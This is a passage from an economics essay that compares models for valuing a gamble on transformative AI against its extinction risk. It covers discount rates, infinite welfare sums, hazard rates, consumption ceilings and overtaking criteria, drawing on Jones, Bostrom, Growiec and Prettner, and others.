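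The best number of generations can be finite even without discounting, but it is very sensitive to the economy's technology. In one of Nakano and Nishimura's undiscounted examples, the planner stops after 117 generations, but raising the exponent on capital in the production function from 0.991 to 0.992 makes it best never to stop. In another example, production is proportional to capital, as it roughly would be under full automation, and the planner discounts each generation by 0.8%. If capital earns 1% per generation, it is best to stop after 95 generations, and if it earns 1.2%, it is best never to stop. An AI economy growing by 30% a year is far above that threshold, so under this method it would never be best to stop.

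### Counting only people now alive

A planner who counts only people alive today has a less arbitrary horizon, because all of them will eventually die. Governments already come close to counting this way when they compare the cost of a safety rule with the value of the lives it would save.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies this approach to AI safety. His planner takes the arrival of AI as given and chooses how much to spend on making it safer. He again values the roughly 40 years that a 40-year-old has left at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. The extinction risk comes once, after ten years, when the person has 30 years left. With a discount rate of about 1% a year, survival is then worth about 120 years of consumption.

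In his main case, the risk is 1% without any safety spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. By comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

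Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and how well the spending works. On average, the planner should spend 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the simulations, the planner should spend nothing, mostly because the risk is small and money does little to reduce it.

None of these figures requires a forecast of growth after AI. Jones estimates the value of survival from what people pay for safety today, so the sum cannot diverge. He points out that AI-driven growth would make survival worth more, which means his estimate is probably too low.

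He also tests what happens if future people count a little. Adding one future generation, equal in size to today's population and with lives worth twice as much as the years a 40-year-old has left, triples the value of survival and raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. If survival were worth ten times as much as in the main case, his equation would give about 40%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also counts only existing people, but asks whether and when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares this with risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People now have about 40 years left on average. If such an AI kept everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more years. Launching it increases life expectancy if

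(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any extinction risk below 97%.

Someone who cares only about living longer does not care what they die of. In slides on AI and growth, Jones (2025) remarks that a person can die from cancer or from AI and only the total risk matters.

Bostrom's 97% cutoff comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years of life. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%. With a 3% discount rate and constant yearly death rates, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth about 33, which lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, the cutoff would be 72%.

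People may also value an extra year less if they already expect a long life. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He models this with CRRA utility over years of life, with a curvature of 0.26. This lowers the cutoff only from 97% to 93% when the lifespans are guaranteed to be 40 and 1,400 years and future years are not discounted. Lowering it to 50% would require a curvature of about 0.8.

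### When to launch

Most of Bostrom's paper concerns timing. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. The trade-off is simplest if life after a successful launch is so long or so good that the years before it hardly matter. People then want the best possible chance of living to see it. Without discounting, they should wait as long as

kδ/(1 − δ) > m₀

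where δ is the current extinction risk from launching, k is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ is the yearly death rate. The left-hand side is the yearly percentage gain in the chance of a safe launch.

With 40 years of life left on average, the annual death rate m₀ is 2.5%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches 20%. At that point, another year's work would raise the chance of survival from 80% to about 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which equals the share of people who would die during that year. If the risk starts at 50%, they should wait about nine years. For people who expect to live ten more years, the death rate is 10%, and they should launch immediately at any risk up to 50%. As Bostrom points out, the old and the sick therefore have more reason to hurry than the young.

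Once life after AI is good enough, the best launch date is nearly the same whether that life is a thousand or ten thousand times better than life today. But infinite welfare sums can't be used to choose a launch date.

In his fuller models, Bostrom expects researchers to make the fastest safety progress just after they have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If the starting risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

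In *full speed ahead*, a response to Bostrom's paper, Haggstrom calls the paper's case for speeding up AI abhorrent. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65. Bostrom says that his results are not policy advice, partly because he leaves out future generations. He notes that his earlier work, which counted them, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

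### Longer lives and the infinite sum

Bostrom assumes that life after AI is better than life today by a fixed multiple, which keeps his totals finite. In the reference gamble, consumption and utility keep rising for as long as people live, so lifespans matter even more. The next table covers only people now alive and treats the 3% time preference as pure impatience. It assumes that everyone lives exactly 40 more years without AI and either 40 or 1,400 more years with it.

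| Curvature γ | Cutoff if people live 40 years with AI | Cutoff if they live 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 76% | all but about one chance in 10³⁶ |
| 1 | 42% | 72% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 37% |

At γ = 0.7, leaving out future people effectively limits the welfare sum only if AI does not greatly extend lives. With lifespans of 1,400 years the sum is still finite, but the cutoff is so close to certainty that no real decision could depend on the difference. At γ = 2, nearly all of the increase comes from the extra years themselves, as it did when Jones let AI halve the death rate.

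Whether the sum is finite depends on how lifespans are distributed as well as on their average. Bostrom uses a constant yearly death rate, under which a few people live far longer than average. A death rate of 2.5% and a time preference of 3% discount the future by 5.5% a year. This is less than the 9% needed for a finite sum at γ = 0.7 and 30% growth, so the sum is infinite even if AI does not extend anyone's life. Restricting the sum to people now alive guarantees that it is finite only if nobody can live beyond some maximum age. Bostrom acknowledges that expected lifespans might be infinite with or without AI if he did not restrict himself to ordinary assumptions.

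### Physical limits to growth

A planner who counts everyone's welfare, forever, can still get a finite sum if growth has to slow down. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky defends an argument that growth must slow down. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, there would have to be several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. At 30% growth, the economy would reach that size in about 540 years.

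Some readers replied that growth need not use more matter, because people can keep finding better uses for the atoms they have. Karnofsky tests this with a deliberately extravagant example, in which the best second of somebody's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a whole year of such seconds. By his reckoning, annual output growing at 2% would be worth more than all of this after 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this makes the date only about a century earlier.) After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better.

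At 30% growth, the economy would reach the first of these levels in about 600 years and the second about 80 years later. Karnofsky grants that he has not proved such growth impossible, but he argues that a trend only a couple of hundred years old gives little reason to expect it.

If each atom can provide only a limited amount of value, long-run growth depends on how quickly people can reach more atoms. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space they can reach grows at most with the cube of time. An economy that grew this way would expand by 3% a year after a century and by 0.3% after a thousand years, and its growth rate would eventually fall below any positive discount rate. Even if the number of people, and with it total utility, grew with the cube of time, the discounted sum would be proportional to

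∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) t³ dt = 6/ρ⁴

This is finite for any positive ρ but can be very large. Cutting ρ from 3% to 0.2% makes it about 50,000 times as large.

The argument assumes that value per atom has a limit, which a planner can doubt. If the planner assigns even a one-in-a-billion probability to 30% growth that never ends, the expected sum at γ = 0.7 is infinite again. An end date keeps the sum finite even then, because the planner ignores later years however good they might be.

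### Saving up to a ceiling

A physical limit on growth also removes the incentive to postpone consumption forever. Because of that incentive, the planner with γ = 0.7 and a 30% return on capital had no best plan.

Camacho, Ruan and Zou (2025), in *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction*, add a maximum capital stock to the same kind of economy, with γ below 1. A best plan then exists for every positive discount rate. If ρ is below the return on capital, the planner builds up to the maximum in a finite time and then consumes all net income forever, because further saving could not add capital.

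In the 30% example, suppose the maximum is a thousand times today's capital. By the formulas of Camacho and colleagues, the planner at first consumes only about 2% of net income and then raises consumption by 38.6% a year. The economy reaches the maximum after about 28 years, compared with 23 if people consumed nothing until then. After reaching the maximum, people consume a thousand times today's income every year.

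### The gamble under a ceiling on consumption

Suppose that in the reference gamble, consumption with AI grows by 30% a year until it reaches a ceiling at some multiple of today's level. The same ceiling applies to ordinary growth, but ordinary growth takes 345 years to multiply consumption by a thousand, so at a 3% discount rate the ceiling hardly affects its welfare sum.

| Highest possible consumption | Years to reach it with AI | Cutoff at γ = 0.7 | Cutoff at γ = 1 | Cutoff at γ = 2 |
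|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times today's | 23 | 67% | 39% | 7.4% |
| 1,000,000 times | 46 | 91% | 51% | 7.4% |
| 1,000,000,000 times | 69 | 98% | 55% | 7.4% |
| 3 × 10⁷⁰ times | 541 | all but one chance in 90 trillion | 58% | 7.4% |
| no ceiling | – | any risk short of certainty | 58% | 7.4% |

The sums in the first four rows are all finite, yet the planner with γ = 0.7 accepts very large risks. The row for 3 × 10⁷⁰ is roughly Karnofsky's limit of a few world economies per atom, applied to each person's consumption. A planner who sets the ceiling there would still gamble on a survival chance of one in 90 trillion. The cutoff would fall to 50% only if growth stopped at about 100 times today's consumption, after some 15 years. There is no physical reason to expect growth to stop that early, although shortages of land, energy or human labour might stop it.

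Replacing the hard stop with slow growth makes little difference. If consumption reaches a million times today's level after 46 years and then grows with the cube of time, the cutoff at γ = 0.7 rises from 91% to 94%.

A consumption ceiling that both futures eventually reach can also reverse the effect of patience. Without a ceiling, lowering ρ makes the planner with γ = 0.7 more willing to gamble, until the sum with AI becomes infinite. With a ceiling of a thousand times today's consumption, the cutoff falls from 67% at a ρ of 3% to 62% at 1% and 26% at 0.2%. As with bounded utility, a patient planner gains little from reaching the ceiling early.

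With the ceiling, the answer at a ρ of 0.2% is therefore fairly cautious, where Growiec and Prettner's grid had no answer. But this answer depends on ordinary growth continuing for 345 years. If people could never reach the ceiling without AI, a patient planner would have a strong reason to take the risk.

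## Extinction hazards and higher discount rates

The welfare sum can also become finite if humanity might not survive to enjoy the later years. Suppose the extinction hazard, m, is the same every year. Humanity then survives for t years with probability e^(−mt), and the weight on well-being in year t becomes

e^(−ρt) × e^(−mt) = e^(−(ρ+m)t)

A constant hazard therefore works exactly like extra time preference. The sum is finite if ρ + m, rather than ρ alone, exceeds (1−γ)g.

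The economist Menahem Yaari showed in 1965 that a person with an uncertain lifespan discounts the future in this way. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, applied the idea to humanity as a whole. It discounted future well-being by only 0.1% a year, solely because of the chance of extinction. A hazard of 0.1% a year means roughly a one-in-ten chance of extinction per century.

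### Which deaths raise the discount rate

Ordinary deaths do not raise a planner's discount rate if births replace the people who die. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate the discount rate when mortality and extinction are the only reasons to discount. The examples in the table assume yearly birth and death rates of 1% and an extinction hazard of 0.1%.

| Whose welfare counts | Discount rate | Example |
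|---|---|---|
| One selfish person | extinction + deaths | 1.1% |
| A family line, or all of humanity | extinction + deaths − births | 0.1% |
| A set of genes | extinction + deaths − part of births | 0.6% |

A selfish person has no reason to care whether they die alone or with everybody else, but a planner who adds up everyone's welfare does, because children can replace the dead only if somebody survives. The third row reflects an evolutionary view, in which a child only partly makes up for a death because it carries only about half of a parent's genes. If births exceeded deaths by one percentage point, the rate in the second row would be −0.9%, too low for the welfare sum to be finite.

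Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that people who believe extinction is likely should discount the future more, which makes them less willing to invest in preventing it. In the reference gamble with log utility and no AI, ending a permanent hazard of 1% a year is worth 60 years of today's consumption. Reducing a hazard of 7% to 6% is worth only seven years, since people would probably die soon anyway, but ending the 7% hazard is worth 160 years. The paradox therefore weakens the case for small reductions much more than the case for removing the hazard. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will work.

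### The hazard needed for a finite sum

In the reference gamble at γ = 0.7, (1−γ)g is 9% and ρ is 3%, so m has to exceed 6% a year. Humanity's expected survival time would then be less than 17 years, and its chance of lasting a century would be about 1 in 400.

Most estimates of the extinction hazard are far below what would make the welfare sum finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an upper bound of one in 870,000 a year for natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Growiec and Prettner think nuclear and biological weapons may shorten humanity's expected lifespan by a factor of ten or a hundred. They expect AI without guaranteed safety to shorten it to decades, but even an expected lifespan of 30 years would imply too low a hazard.

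| Hazard | Per year | Expected survival | Growth above which the sum is infinite (γ = 0.7, ρ = 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes, upper bound | 0.0001% | 870,000 years | 10.0% |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10.3% |
| Extinction expected in 30 years | 3.3% | 30 years | 21% |
| Needed for 30% growth | 6% | 17 years | 30% |

A planner could instead choose a higher ρ, but 9% is well outside the usual range. Growiec and Prettner regard 0.2% to 5% as realistic. The 2% that most of the experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues accepted was a full discount rate, so its time-preference component is normally lower. Experiments on individuals produce much higher rates. *The Paradox of Doom* cites an average of about 33% a year, compared with around 5% in macroeconomic models. But at 33%, well-being ten years from now would count for less than 4% as much as well-being today. Few people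 would want a government to discount their children's well-being that heavily, even if they are very impatient with their own money.

Adding a hazard to an observed ρ may also count extinction risk twice. If people's impatience already reflects some fear of extinction, the 3% includes part of m.

In the next table, the planner accepts a high rate anyway and applies it to the futures with and without AI. The immediate extinction risk is in addition to the permanent hazard.

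| ρ + m | Expected survival if ρ = 3% | Cutoff at γ = 0.7 | Cutoff at γ = 1 | Cutoff at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | no limit | any risk short of certainty | 58% | 7.4% |
| 10% | 14 years | 83% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 12% | 11 years | 61% | 27% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 6 years | 30% | 19% | 7.7% |

The planner with γ = 0.7 still accepts an 83% risk at a combined rate of 10%. The highest risk it accepts falls to 50% only when the combined rate reaches about 13.8%, at which humanity would expect to last nine years. A hazard can therefore make this planner's sum finite, but the planner becomes cautious only if humanity's expected future is very short.

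### Why the hazard has to last

The argument so far requires the hazard to continue forever, but many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated in a few years. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a period of rapid progress that lasts 18 months at full speed. Following a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan assumes a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI during this period. If losing control meant extinction, the average hazard would be above 90% a year, far more than the 6% needed.

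But if the hazard then disappeared, the period would only multiply the rest of the welfare sum by one quarter, leaving it infinite. A risk of 1% a month, the group's proposed limit for each leading AI company, would likewise make the sum finite only if companies ran that risk for ever.

More generally, if humanity has any chance of surviving forever, expected welfare is at least that chance multiplied by the sum without the hazard. When that sum is infinite, expected welfare can be finite only if extinction is certain in the long run.

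The welfare sum can be infinite even if extinction is certain to happen eventually. Suppose the annual hazard is 1/t after t years, so that it is 10% after ten years and 1% after a hundred. The chance of survival then falls toward zero only in proportion to 1/t, while the discounted utility of the survivors grows exponentially at 6% a year. Expected discounted utility therefore eventually grows without limit, and the sum is infinite. For the sum to be finite, the average hazard has to stay above 6% in the long run.

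Uncertainty about the hazard has a similar effect. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 99% chance that the hazard is 10% a year for ever and a 1% chance that it is only 0.1%. The expected sum is infinite, even though the average hazard is almost 10%, which looks high enough to keep the sum finite. Humanity is very unlikely to survive for a century under the higher hazard, so anyone alive by then would almost certainly be living under the lower one. From then on they would face a hazard of about 0.15% a year, which is too low to keep the sum finite.

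### Richer societies and the demand for safety

A society can also spend money to reduce the hazard. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, technology A grows at a constant rate, and a planner chooses the share x of potential output that people consume. The rest pays for safety, which includes giving up dangerous methods of production. The hazard is

m = h·A^α·x^β

where h is a constant, α determines how much better technology raises the hazard, and β how much a cut in consumption lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β exceeds α, so a society can always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety.

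At first, the planner may spend nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption becomes less valuable and survival becomes more valuable. The planner then allocates a shrinking share of output to consumption, although consumption still grows.

How the hazard changes over time depends on γ, because the planner weighs the benefit of more consumption against the risk of extinction. A 1% rise in consumption adds utility in proportion to C^(1−γ), while a 1% rise in the hazard lowers expected welfare in proportion to the hazard times the value of humanity's future. If γ exceeds 1, the value of the future has an upper limit while the benefit of more consumption shrinks, so the planner keeps reducing the hazard and humanity has a chance of surviving forever. That chance is about 65% in a simulation with γ = 1.5, ρ = 2% and a current hazard of 0.1%.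 With log utility, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever.

If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the benefit of consumption, and the planner lets the hazard settle at a positive constant:

m* = (1−γ)(ρ − ρmin)/(β + γ − 1), where ρmin = (1−γ)(1 − α/β)g

A finite sum seems to require a permanent hazard, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner have to assume that ρ exceeds ρmin, which is the same condition that applies without a hazard. Consumption grows at (1 − α/β)g in the long run, so ρmin is (1 − γ) times consumption growth. The table uses their values of α = 1 and β = 2, with γ = 0.7 and ρ = 3%.

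| Growth of technology | Long-run growth of consumption | ρmin | Hazard the planner chooses | Expected survival at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.48% | 210 years |
| 10% | 5% | 1.5% | 0.26% | 380 years |
| 19% | 9.5% | 2.85% | 0.026% | 3,800 years |
| 30% | 15% | 4.5% | no best plan | – |

Faster growth makes the future more valuable, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard approaches zero as ρmin approaches ρ, the point at which the sum would become infinite without a hazard. A planner who can reduce the hazard therefore cannot rely on it to keep the sum finite.

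Societies may not behave like this. The philosopher David Thorstad objected to a 2020 version of the model in which consumption caused the danger. *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports that he thought technology was the more plausible cause, in which case growing rich gives little reason to expect safety. The 2024 model partly addresses this objection by making the hazard depend on technology, but it still assumes that money can always buy enough safety. If β were no greater than α, societies could avoid extinction only by letting consumption fall to zero.

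In a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) stress that stagnation is also risky if dangerous technologies already exist. This existing risk affects the reference gamble even when the sums are finite. Suppose the world without AI has a permanent extinction hazard of 0.1%, and an AI that does not kill everyone at once would remove it. The cutoff rises only from 58% to 60% with log utility, but from 7.4% to 10.5% at γ = 2, where people gain little from growth and relatively more from a longer future. Growiec and Prettner point out that AI could instead raise the background hazard, for example by helping people design deadly pathogens.

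### Hazards that rise with consumption

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that makes the economy grow but does not reduce the dangers that growth creates. In these cases, the world without AI has no extinction risk. In the first version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so under steady growth it rises by the same amount every year. The chance of survival then falls faster than any exponential, and the welfare sum with AI is finite however weakly the hazard depends on consumption.

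With 30% growth and a discount rate ρ of 3%, the planner with γ = 0.7 accepts an extinction hazard that starts at about 5.2% a year and rises by 0.14 percentage points annually. This assumes starting consumption of 47,000, which the paper's results imply. Expected survival is then 14 years. With log utility, the planner accepts a starting hazard of about 0.9%, and expected survival is 52 years.

For γ = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner report a tolerable hazard too small for their numerical method to distinguish from zero, and conclude that the planner should never build such an AI. But their formula has a solution, with a hazard that starts at about one in 23,000 a year, so the planner would accept an AI within that very strict limit.

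In the second version, the hazard rises towards a fixed limit. With 30% growth, it nears that limit within a few years, so it behaves almost like a constant hazard that applies only in the AI future. The next table shows the highest limit that the planner accepts at ρ = 3%. The last column repeats the calculation with a constant hazard and a year of life worth six years of consumption.

| Curvature γ | Highest long-run hazard, as published | Expected survival at that hazard | Highest constant hazard if v = 6 |
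|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.9% a year | 11 years | 7.7% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 60 years | 2.3% |
| 1.5 | 0.0088% | 11,000 years | 0.54% |
| 2 | 0.000036% | 2.8 million years | 0.25% |

At γ = 0.7, the planner gives up a safe future for one that lasts 11 years on average. The gamble is attractive because about half of its expected welfare comes from the period after year 24, which humanity has only about a 12% chance of reaching.

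The discount rate ρ has little effect on the extinction hazard this planner will accept. With 30% growth, the highest acceptable hazard is 8.5% when ρ is 1% and 9.2% when ρ is 5%. AI raises the growth rate of the main part of flow utility by (1−γ)(gAI − g0), or about 8.5 percentage points a year, and a hazard of roughly that size cancels this gain at any discount rate.

The strict limits on acceptable hazard at higher curvature again depend on the consumption level at which utility is zero. Valuing a year of life at six years of consumption raises the acceptable hazard about 60-fold at γ = 1.5 and 7,000-fold at γ = 2. The published acceptable hazard for γ = 2 is less than a third of the upper bound on natural extinction risk, so the planner would reject an AI that posed far less risk than asteroids and supervolcanoes might already pose.

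Where the sum without AI is infinite, at γ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2%, the entry in both tables is "no TAI". This is correct for the hazard that rises without limit, because the sum with AI is then finite, but not for the hazard with a limit. At 30% growth, the sum with AI is also infinite unless the limit is at least 8.8% a year. Below that, the planner is comparing two infinite sums, so the entry should be "not defined", as in the table for immediate extinction.

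A small background extinction hazard in both futures would make the welfare sum without AI finite, but it would also reverse the planner's decision. If that hazard were 0.4% a year, the planner who had refused any danger from AI would accept an additional hazard of about 8.5% a year.

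## Overtaking criteria: comparing paths without a finite sum

A planner can't subtract one infinite welfare sum from another, but can compare two futures by their total welfare up to year 100, year 1,000 and so on. If one future's total is higher from some date onward, the planner has a reason to prefer that future. Economists developed this overtaking criterion because they did not want to discount the future, but it works just as well for discounted sums that diverge.

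### Ramsey's shortfall from bliss

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments, and without discounting, the total utility of a society that lasts for ever is usually infinite. So he measured how far each plan falls short of perfection. He called the highest rate of enjoyment that an economy can reach or approach "bliss", written B, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall:

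∫₀^∞ (B − u(c(t))) dt

The total shortfall from bliss is finite if society approaches bliss fast enough. If society never approaches it, the shortfall is infinite, so Ramsey considered any plan that gets there infinitely more desirable than one that does not.

John Maynard Keynes explained the rule for the best plan to Ramsey as follows. If a nation that saves z pounds a year spends one pound more, it gains the utility of that pound but delays its whole approach to bliss by 1/z of a year, which loses (B − u)/z in utility. At the best rate of saving, the gain equals the loss. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest. With CRRA utility and γ above 1, the best share of income to save is 1/γ whatever the interest rate, or half at γ = 2.

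In the reference gamble with γ = 2, bliss is the utility ceiling ū, which equals 7. Flow utility falls short of bliss by 1/c, and the total shortfall under steady growth is 1/g. That shortfall equals 50 years of today's consumption without AI and 3.3 years with it. A perfectly safe AI is therefore worth 46.7 years of today's consumption, even though both undiscounted welfare sums are infinite.

The method breaks down once extinction is possible. After extinction, utility falls short of bliss by 7 in every year for ever, so the expected shortfall with AI is

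(1−δ) × 3.3 + δ × ∞

which is infinite for any positive δ. A planner who follows Ramsey refuses even a one-in-a-billion risk, and cannot tell a 1% risk from a 99% risk, because both have an infinite expected shortfall. Ramsey had assumed that the community would last for ever and that no misfortune would sweep away its savings. He named wars and earthquakes as the most serious factor that he had neglected.

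Ramsey's method also needs a ceiling on utility. He dismissed the possibility of unlimited enjoyment because he thought economic causes alone could never provide it. But utility has no upper bound when it is logarithmic or when γ = 0.7, so a planner with either has no bliss level to measure from.

### Running totals

The overtaking criterion compares two paths directly, without needing a ceiling on utility. Suppose path A gives 5 units of utility every year, while path B gives 3 a year for ten years and 6 a year after that. After ten years, A is ahead by 50 to 30. After 30 years, both totals are 150, and B is ahead from then on. The criterion therefore ranks B above A, even though both sums are infinite.

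Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, trace the exact definition to the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, who published it in 1965. For continuous time, it says that path a is at least as good as path b if there is some date T₀ such that

∫₀^T (u_a(t) − u_b(t)) dt ≥ 0 for every T after T₀

Under a variant called the catching-up criterion, which David Gale proposed in 1967, a path can count as at least as good as another even if its running total stays behind, as long as the gap shrinks to zero. For example, suppose a path's utility is ½ in the first year, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on, which adds up to 1. Putting a year of zero utility in front leaves the total unchanged but keeps the running total behind at every date. Overtaking ranks the delayed path lower, while catching-up ranks the two equally.

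Neither criterion can rank every pair of paths. Jonsson and Voorneveld compare a path that alternates between good and bad years, (1, 0, 1, 0, …), with the same path postponed by a year and with ½ added at the start, (½, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). The original path's running total is ½ higher after every odd year and ½ lower after every even year. This alternation never ends, so neither path counts as at least as good as the other.

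Overtaking is attractive mainly because it keeps decisions over an infinite horizon consistent with decisions over long finite ones. If a planner would choose B over A for every finite horizon longer than 30 years, it would be odd to choose A when the horizon is infinite.

### Adding risk to the comparison

Von Weizsäcker's criterion ranks paths that are certain, and the AI decision is a gamble. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, extend it by comparing expected running totals. For the reference gamble, where extinction is worth zero, the planner adopts AI if

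(1−δ) ∫₀^T e^(−ρt) u_AI(t) dt > ∫₀^T e^(−ρt) u_0(t) dt

at every date T after some point. Setting ρ to zero removes the discounting.

Using expectations is an added assumption, since the definition of overtaking doesn't cover probabilities. A planner could instead choose the option more likely to produce the path that overtakes the other. If humanity survives, the AI path overtakes the ordinary one at any curvature, and if everybody dies, the ordinary path overtakes it. Such a planner would accept any risk below 50%, whether γ is 0.7 or 2, because this rule ignores how much better or worse each path is. Expected running totals avoid this defect and give the same cutoffs as before whenever both sums are finite.

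### The reference gamble under overtaking

| Time preference ρ | Cutoff at γ = 0.7 | Cutoff at γ = 1 | Cutoff at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | any risk short of certainty | 58% | 7.4% |
| 0.2% | any risk short of certainty | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | any risk short of certainty | 93.1% | 0.07% |
| 0 | any risk short of certainty | 93.3% | 0% |

At γ = 0.7 and ρ = 3%, the running total without AI never exceeds 227.8, while the total with AI eventually grows by 6% a year. Multiplying the total with AI by any positive chance of survival only delays when it overtakes the total without AI. This takes about 99 years if the extinction risk is 99%, and about 254 years if the chance of survival is one in a million. Without discounting, overtaking at a 99% extinction risk takes 81 years.

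With log utility and no discounting, flow utility is 6 + gt, so the running total after T years is 6T + gT²/2. The second term eventually dwarfs the first, and the planner adopts AI if (1−δ)·gAI exceeds g0. The cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − g0/gAI = 1 − 2/30

or 93.3%. The value of a year of life has dropped out altogether, because it affects only the first term. But the lead can take a very long time to arrive. At a 50% risk, the gamble moves ahead after 46 years, at 90% after 1,080 years, and at 93% only after some 11,000.

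At γ = 2, the planner refuses every extinction risk, however small, because AI can add at most 46.7 to the total, while the expected loss from extinction grows by 7δ every year without limit. At a 1% risk, the gamble's running total is slightly lower than ordinary growth's for the first six months, then higher for more than six centuries. The gap peaks after 133 years, at about 34 years of today's consumption, and then shrinks by 0.07 a year until ordinary growth's total becomes permanently higher after about 670 years. Jones's cutoffs also approach zero as his discount rate falls.

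A planner who counted only the next 500 years would accept this 1% risk, but one who counts all future years refuses it. The refusal also depends on the world without AI having no extinction risk. If that world instead carries a permanent extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, which a successful AI would remove, the expected total without AI never exceeds about 6,950, while the expected total with AI grows without limit. The planner with γ = 2 would then accept any risk short of certainty, although at a 99% risk the expected total with AI would take about 99,000 years to overtake the total without it.

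A physical limit on growth has the opposite effect. If consumption eventually stops at a thousand times today's level in both futures, the AI path gains only a finite lead, and the undiscounted cutoff falls to zero whatever the curvature of utility. With log utility, an AI path with a 1% risk falls behind after about 8,600 years. A planner who does not discount therefore needs to know whether growth and background dangers will last forever, which no forecast can establish.

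### Growiec and Prettner's undefined cells

In the five cells that Growiec and Prettner label "not defined", the welfare sums with and without AI are both infinite. Under the overtaking criterion, the answer in all five is to accept the gamble on AI. Utility in these cells grows faster with AI than without it, so the gamble eventually moves ahead if there is any chance of survival. In the slowest case, where AI raises growth only to 5%, this takes about 120 years with a 50% extinction risk and about 600 years with a 99% risk.

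Their results show a similar gap at the same discount rate when the extinction hazard rises towards a limit. With 30% growth, any long-run hazard below about 8.5% a year is acceptable under the overtaking criterion.

Growiec and Prettner treat the case without discounting as obvious, since a future that never ends has infinite value and one that ends does not. The overtaking criterion gives the same ranking when extinction is certain. If AI provided 50 years of 30% growth and then killed everyone, total welfare under ordinary growth would pass the AI path's total after about 290 years, at γ = 0.7. But their argument does not cover a gamble that humanity might survive, because then both options have infinite value. Under the overtaking criterion with γ = 0.7, the gamble is better whatever the odds of survival.

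### Paying for safety, waiting and saving

Overtaking breaks the tie between a 1% extinction risk and a 99% risk, because the first leaves 99% of the running total and the second leaves 1%, which is always less. The criterion also determines, once again, how much consumption the planner would give up for safety. At γ = 0.7 and ρ = 3%, the planner would give up just under 30% of all future consumption to remove a 10% risk, the same as the result from ratios of infinite utilities.

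The planner can also weigh the loss from a delay against the gain in safety. Launching AI a year later lowers everyone's consumption in the far future by 24%, which at γ = 0.7 lowers the growing part of their utility by 8%. A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival from 50% to at least 54.4%. A ten-year delay lowers that part of utility by 57%, so even if it removed all risk, the planner would accept it only if the initial risk was above 57%.

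With log utility and no discounting, the same method recommends almost unlimited sacrifice. A permanent cut in consumption lowers log utility by a fixed amount each year, whereas a higher chance of survival adds an amount that grows every year. The planner would therefore give up nine tenths of all future consumption to reduce the extinction risk from 50% to 49.9999%, and the gains would exceed the losses after nearly eight million years. The planner would also accept any finite delay for any reduction in risk. Yet if AI could never become safer, the planner would accept a 93% risk of extinction today.

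Overtaking can rank saving plans and still leave no best one. In the economy with a 30% return on capital, γ = 0.7 and ρ = 3%, a saving rate of 90% overtakes one of 40% after about 22 years. A rate of 95% overtakes one of 90%, and so on, but at 100% nobody consumes anything. *Constructing the Optimal Solutions to the Undiscounted Continuous-Time Infinite Horizon Optimization Problems* (2008) uses a weaker standard, under which a plan is optimal if no other plan overtakes it. No plan meets that standard here either, because for every feasible plan there is another that overtakes it.

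Chichilnisky and colleagues mention Gale's problem of how to eat a cake of fixed size over endless time, which none of these criteria solves satisfactorily. If each extra bite adds less utility than the last, sharing the cake equally among more generations always overtakes sharing it among fewer, but sharing it equally among all generations leaves each with nothing.

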